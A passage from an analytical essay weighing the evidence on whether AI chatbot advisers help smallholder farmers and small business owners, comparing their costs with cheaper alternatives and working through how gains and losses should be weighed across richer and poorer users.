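Recorded messages, which cost $0.15 in Odisha, are harder for AI advisers to beat on cost than extension agents, who cost $30 to $35 per farmer each year. Advocates often compare AI advisers with extension agents.

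The World Bank suggests that generative AI could cut the cost of earlier digital services by another factor of ten. It cites an OpenAI page about Farmer.Chat, which gives an early estimate that the tool could cut the cost of extension from $35 per farmer to $0.35. The lower figure is a tenth of the cost of showing farmers videos in groups, but more than twice the cost of the messages in Odisha. The bank's blog post gives a higher figure for AI services today, about $1.50 per farmer each year, most of it for registering farmers and getting them to use the service. This is close to the average of $1.75 that Devex reports for 15 climate advice services in 2021.

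At $1.50, an AI adviser has to earn the average farmer at least $1.35 a year more than recorded messages do. That is about 0.34% of a $400 harvest, and an AI adviser may well achieve it. But a trial would need roughly 340,000 farmers in each group to detect a difference that small, under the assumptions used earlier. Neither of the large Farmer.Chat trials has a group that gets recorded messages instead, so neither will show whether a chatbot is worth the extra money.

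Weather forecasts are another alternative to chatbots, and the evidence for them is better. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) lists five randomized trials that estimated the value of forecasts to farmers. Four found gains of between $5 and $141 per farmer, and the fifth is the Telangana trial. Most of the trials gave farmers a forecast without any farming advice. AI weather models now produce such forecasts, and an accurate one should be worth about the same to a farmer however it was produced, if she receives it in time and believes it. This evidence is the strongest part of the advocates' case, but it has little bearing on chatbots.

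The Gates Foundation (2025) has pledged $1.4 billion between 2026 and 2029 to help smallholders adapt to climate change, and AI forecasts are only one of the things it will fund. Gates also recommends better seed, and reports that a drought-resistant maize gave one group of Kenyan farmers 66% more grain. That figure should be treated with the same caution as the ones for Virtual Agronomist. Still, money spent on a chatbot can't also be spent on seed, and advice doesn't replace seed.

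### Who counts when some gain and others lose

Suppose two shop owners earn 8,000 and 31,000 shillings a month, and AI advice lowers the first owner's profit by 10% and raises the second's by 15%. They now earn 7,200 and 35,650, so their combined profit has risen by about 10%, from 39,000 to 42,850, even though the first owner is worse off. These figures are invented but resemble the Kenyan estimates.

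Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a shilling counts when a poorer person receives it. For each of four answers, the table shows the equal income, the amount that would be exactly as good as the actual unequal incomes if both owners earned it.

| How to weigh the two owners | Equal income before | Equal income after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shilling counts the same | 19,500 | 21,425 | +9.9% |
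| Add up the logarithm of each profit | 15,748 | 16,021 | +1.7% |
| Add up minus one over each profit | 12,718 | 11,980 | −5.8% |
| Only the poorer owner counts | 8,000 | 7,200 | −10.0% |

If welfare is measured by the logarithm of profit, equal percentage changes count equally, so a shilling counts 3.9 times as much for the poorer owner (31,000 ÷ 8,000). The log of the poorer owner's profit falls by 0.105 and the log of the richer owner's rises by 0.140, so the mean rises by 0.017. If welfare is instead measured as minus one over profit, a shilling counts 15 times as much for the poorer owner (3.9 squared). The poorer owner's score then falls by 13.9 millionths and the richer owner's rises by 4.2 millionths, so total welfare falls.

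The richer owner gains 4,650 shillings and the poorer one loses 800. Anyone who thinks a shilling matters more than about 5.8 times as much to the poorer owner should therefore reject the trade. Reasonable people disagree about the right ratio, but an organization that aims to end poverty, such as the World Bank, can hardly value a shilling equally for both owners.

The result measured in logarithms is also sensitive to the size of the richer owner's gain. The mean log rises only if that gain exceeds 11.1%, the increase needed to offset a 10% fall. The real gain among Kenya's stronger firms is uncertain, and the estimate shrank by almost half when the researchers limited the influence of the largest answers. A similar cut would reduce the 15% gain in the example to about 8%. Total profit would still rise by 4%, but the mean log would fall.

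In principle the richer owner could hand over 800 shillings and still be 3,850 ahead, but nothing requires this. A funder could instead offer the tool only to owners who are already doing well, if it could identify them. Nobody would be worse off except any rivals who lost customers to those owners. But the charity money would go to the better-off half, which is an odd result for a programme meant to help people who are usually left behind.

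### The advocates' best replies

AI advice is cheap to provide, so a small benefit can cover the provider's costs, but users bear the losses from following bad advice. For the weaker Kenyan firms, the estimated loss of profit was about $19 a month, several times what the adviser cost per owner.

Advocates also correctly point out that most results are null, not harmful. Only the Kenyan trial has found clear harm from AI advice to small firms, and a single trial shouldn't settle the matter. But most of the null results come from trials that could not have detected a moderate loss among poorer users, so they are weak evidence that the tools are harmless. They are no evidence that everyone gains, which the advocates' claim also requires.

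The most important caveat is that the Kenyan owners used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Today's models are far better, so the trial may be weak evidence about them.

Better models should make fewer bad suggestions. In Kenya, the AI adviser proposed free gifts and bulk discounts to a milk seller whose supplier had just raised prices. A current model would be more likely to ask what the seller earned on each litre and warn against giving milk away. If a good model could tell that four of its five ideas would lose money, it would not leave the owner to choose among them.

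A better model still could not have found the seller a reliable yogurt supplier, which was the next problem. Nor can better models bring customers to a badly placed stall or lend an owner money for stock, and their advice depends on what the owner tells them. When the GiveDirectly recipient asked about quick profits, Claude suggested poultry. This is only one anecdote, and a longer conversation might have gone better, but the advice sounds sensible and suits somebody with more money.

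Farmers may not be using the best models. According to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), the non-profit uses smaller models such as GPT-4o Mini, which it trains further on farming questions, to serve more than a million users cheaply. Small models are also improving quickly, so relying on them mostly delays the benefits of progress rather than preventing them.

### Has anyone tested the newer models?

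Few trials address this question, and none appears to have repeated the Kenyan experiment with a newer model and measured profit. The experiment in Argentina, which used a 2025 model, found that AI helped less educated people most, but the participants were writing an email, not running a shop.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports on students who practised business skills with an AI tool called Vantage. The 36 students with the tool averaged 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for the 16 without it. The sample is small and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.047). Five of the nine sites contributed no data to the comparison, four because they had no comparison group and one because it had recorded no scores. Even if the gain is real, it is a gain in the quality of plans, and the weaker Kenyan owners seem to have gone wrong after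 they had ideas, when they chose one and spent money on it.

The most encouraging result the World Bank cites comes from a study of start-ups in an accelerator, a programme that coaches young companies. Telling these start-ups how other firms had used AI successfully raised their own use of it by 44% and almost doubled their revenue. An effect that large deserves some suspicion. The accelerator had also already selected these founders, who probably have more in common with Kenya's stronger business owners than with its weaker ones.

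Newer models can also do things that the Kenyan adviser could not, which may matter more than better advice. The World Bank says the next step for Maharashtra's chatbot is to help farmers with tasks such as filling in forms for government payments. A national chatbot, Kisan e-Mitra, has already answered more than 8 million questions about one such payment. A farmer who gets money she was entitled to doesn't have to choose among suggestions or find cash to carry them out, and the payment doesn't change the price her neighbours get for their crops. Help with payments would also be easier to test than advice, because the government's records would show whether more eligible farmers were paid in districts that got the chatbot first. Researchers wouldn't have to rely on farmers' memories of last month's profit.
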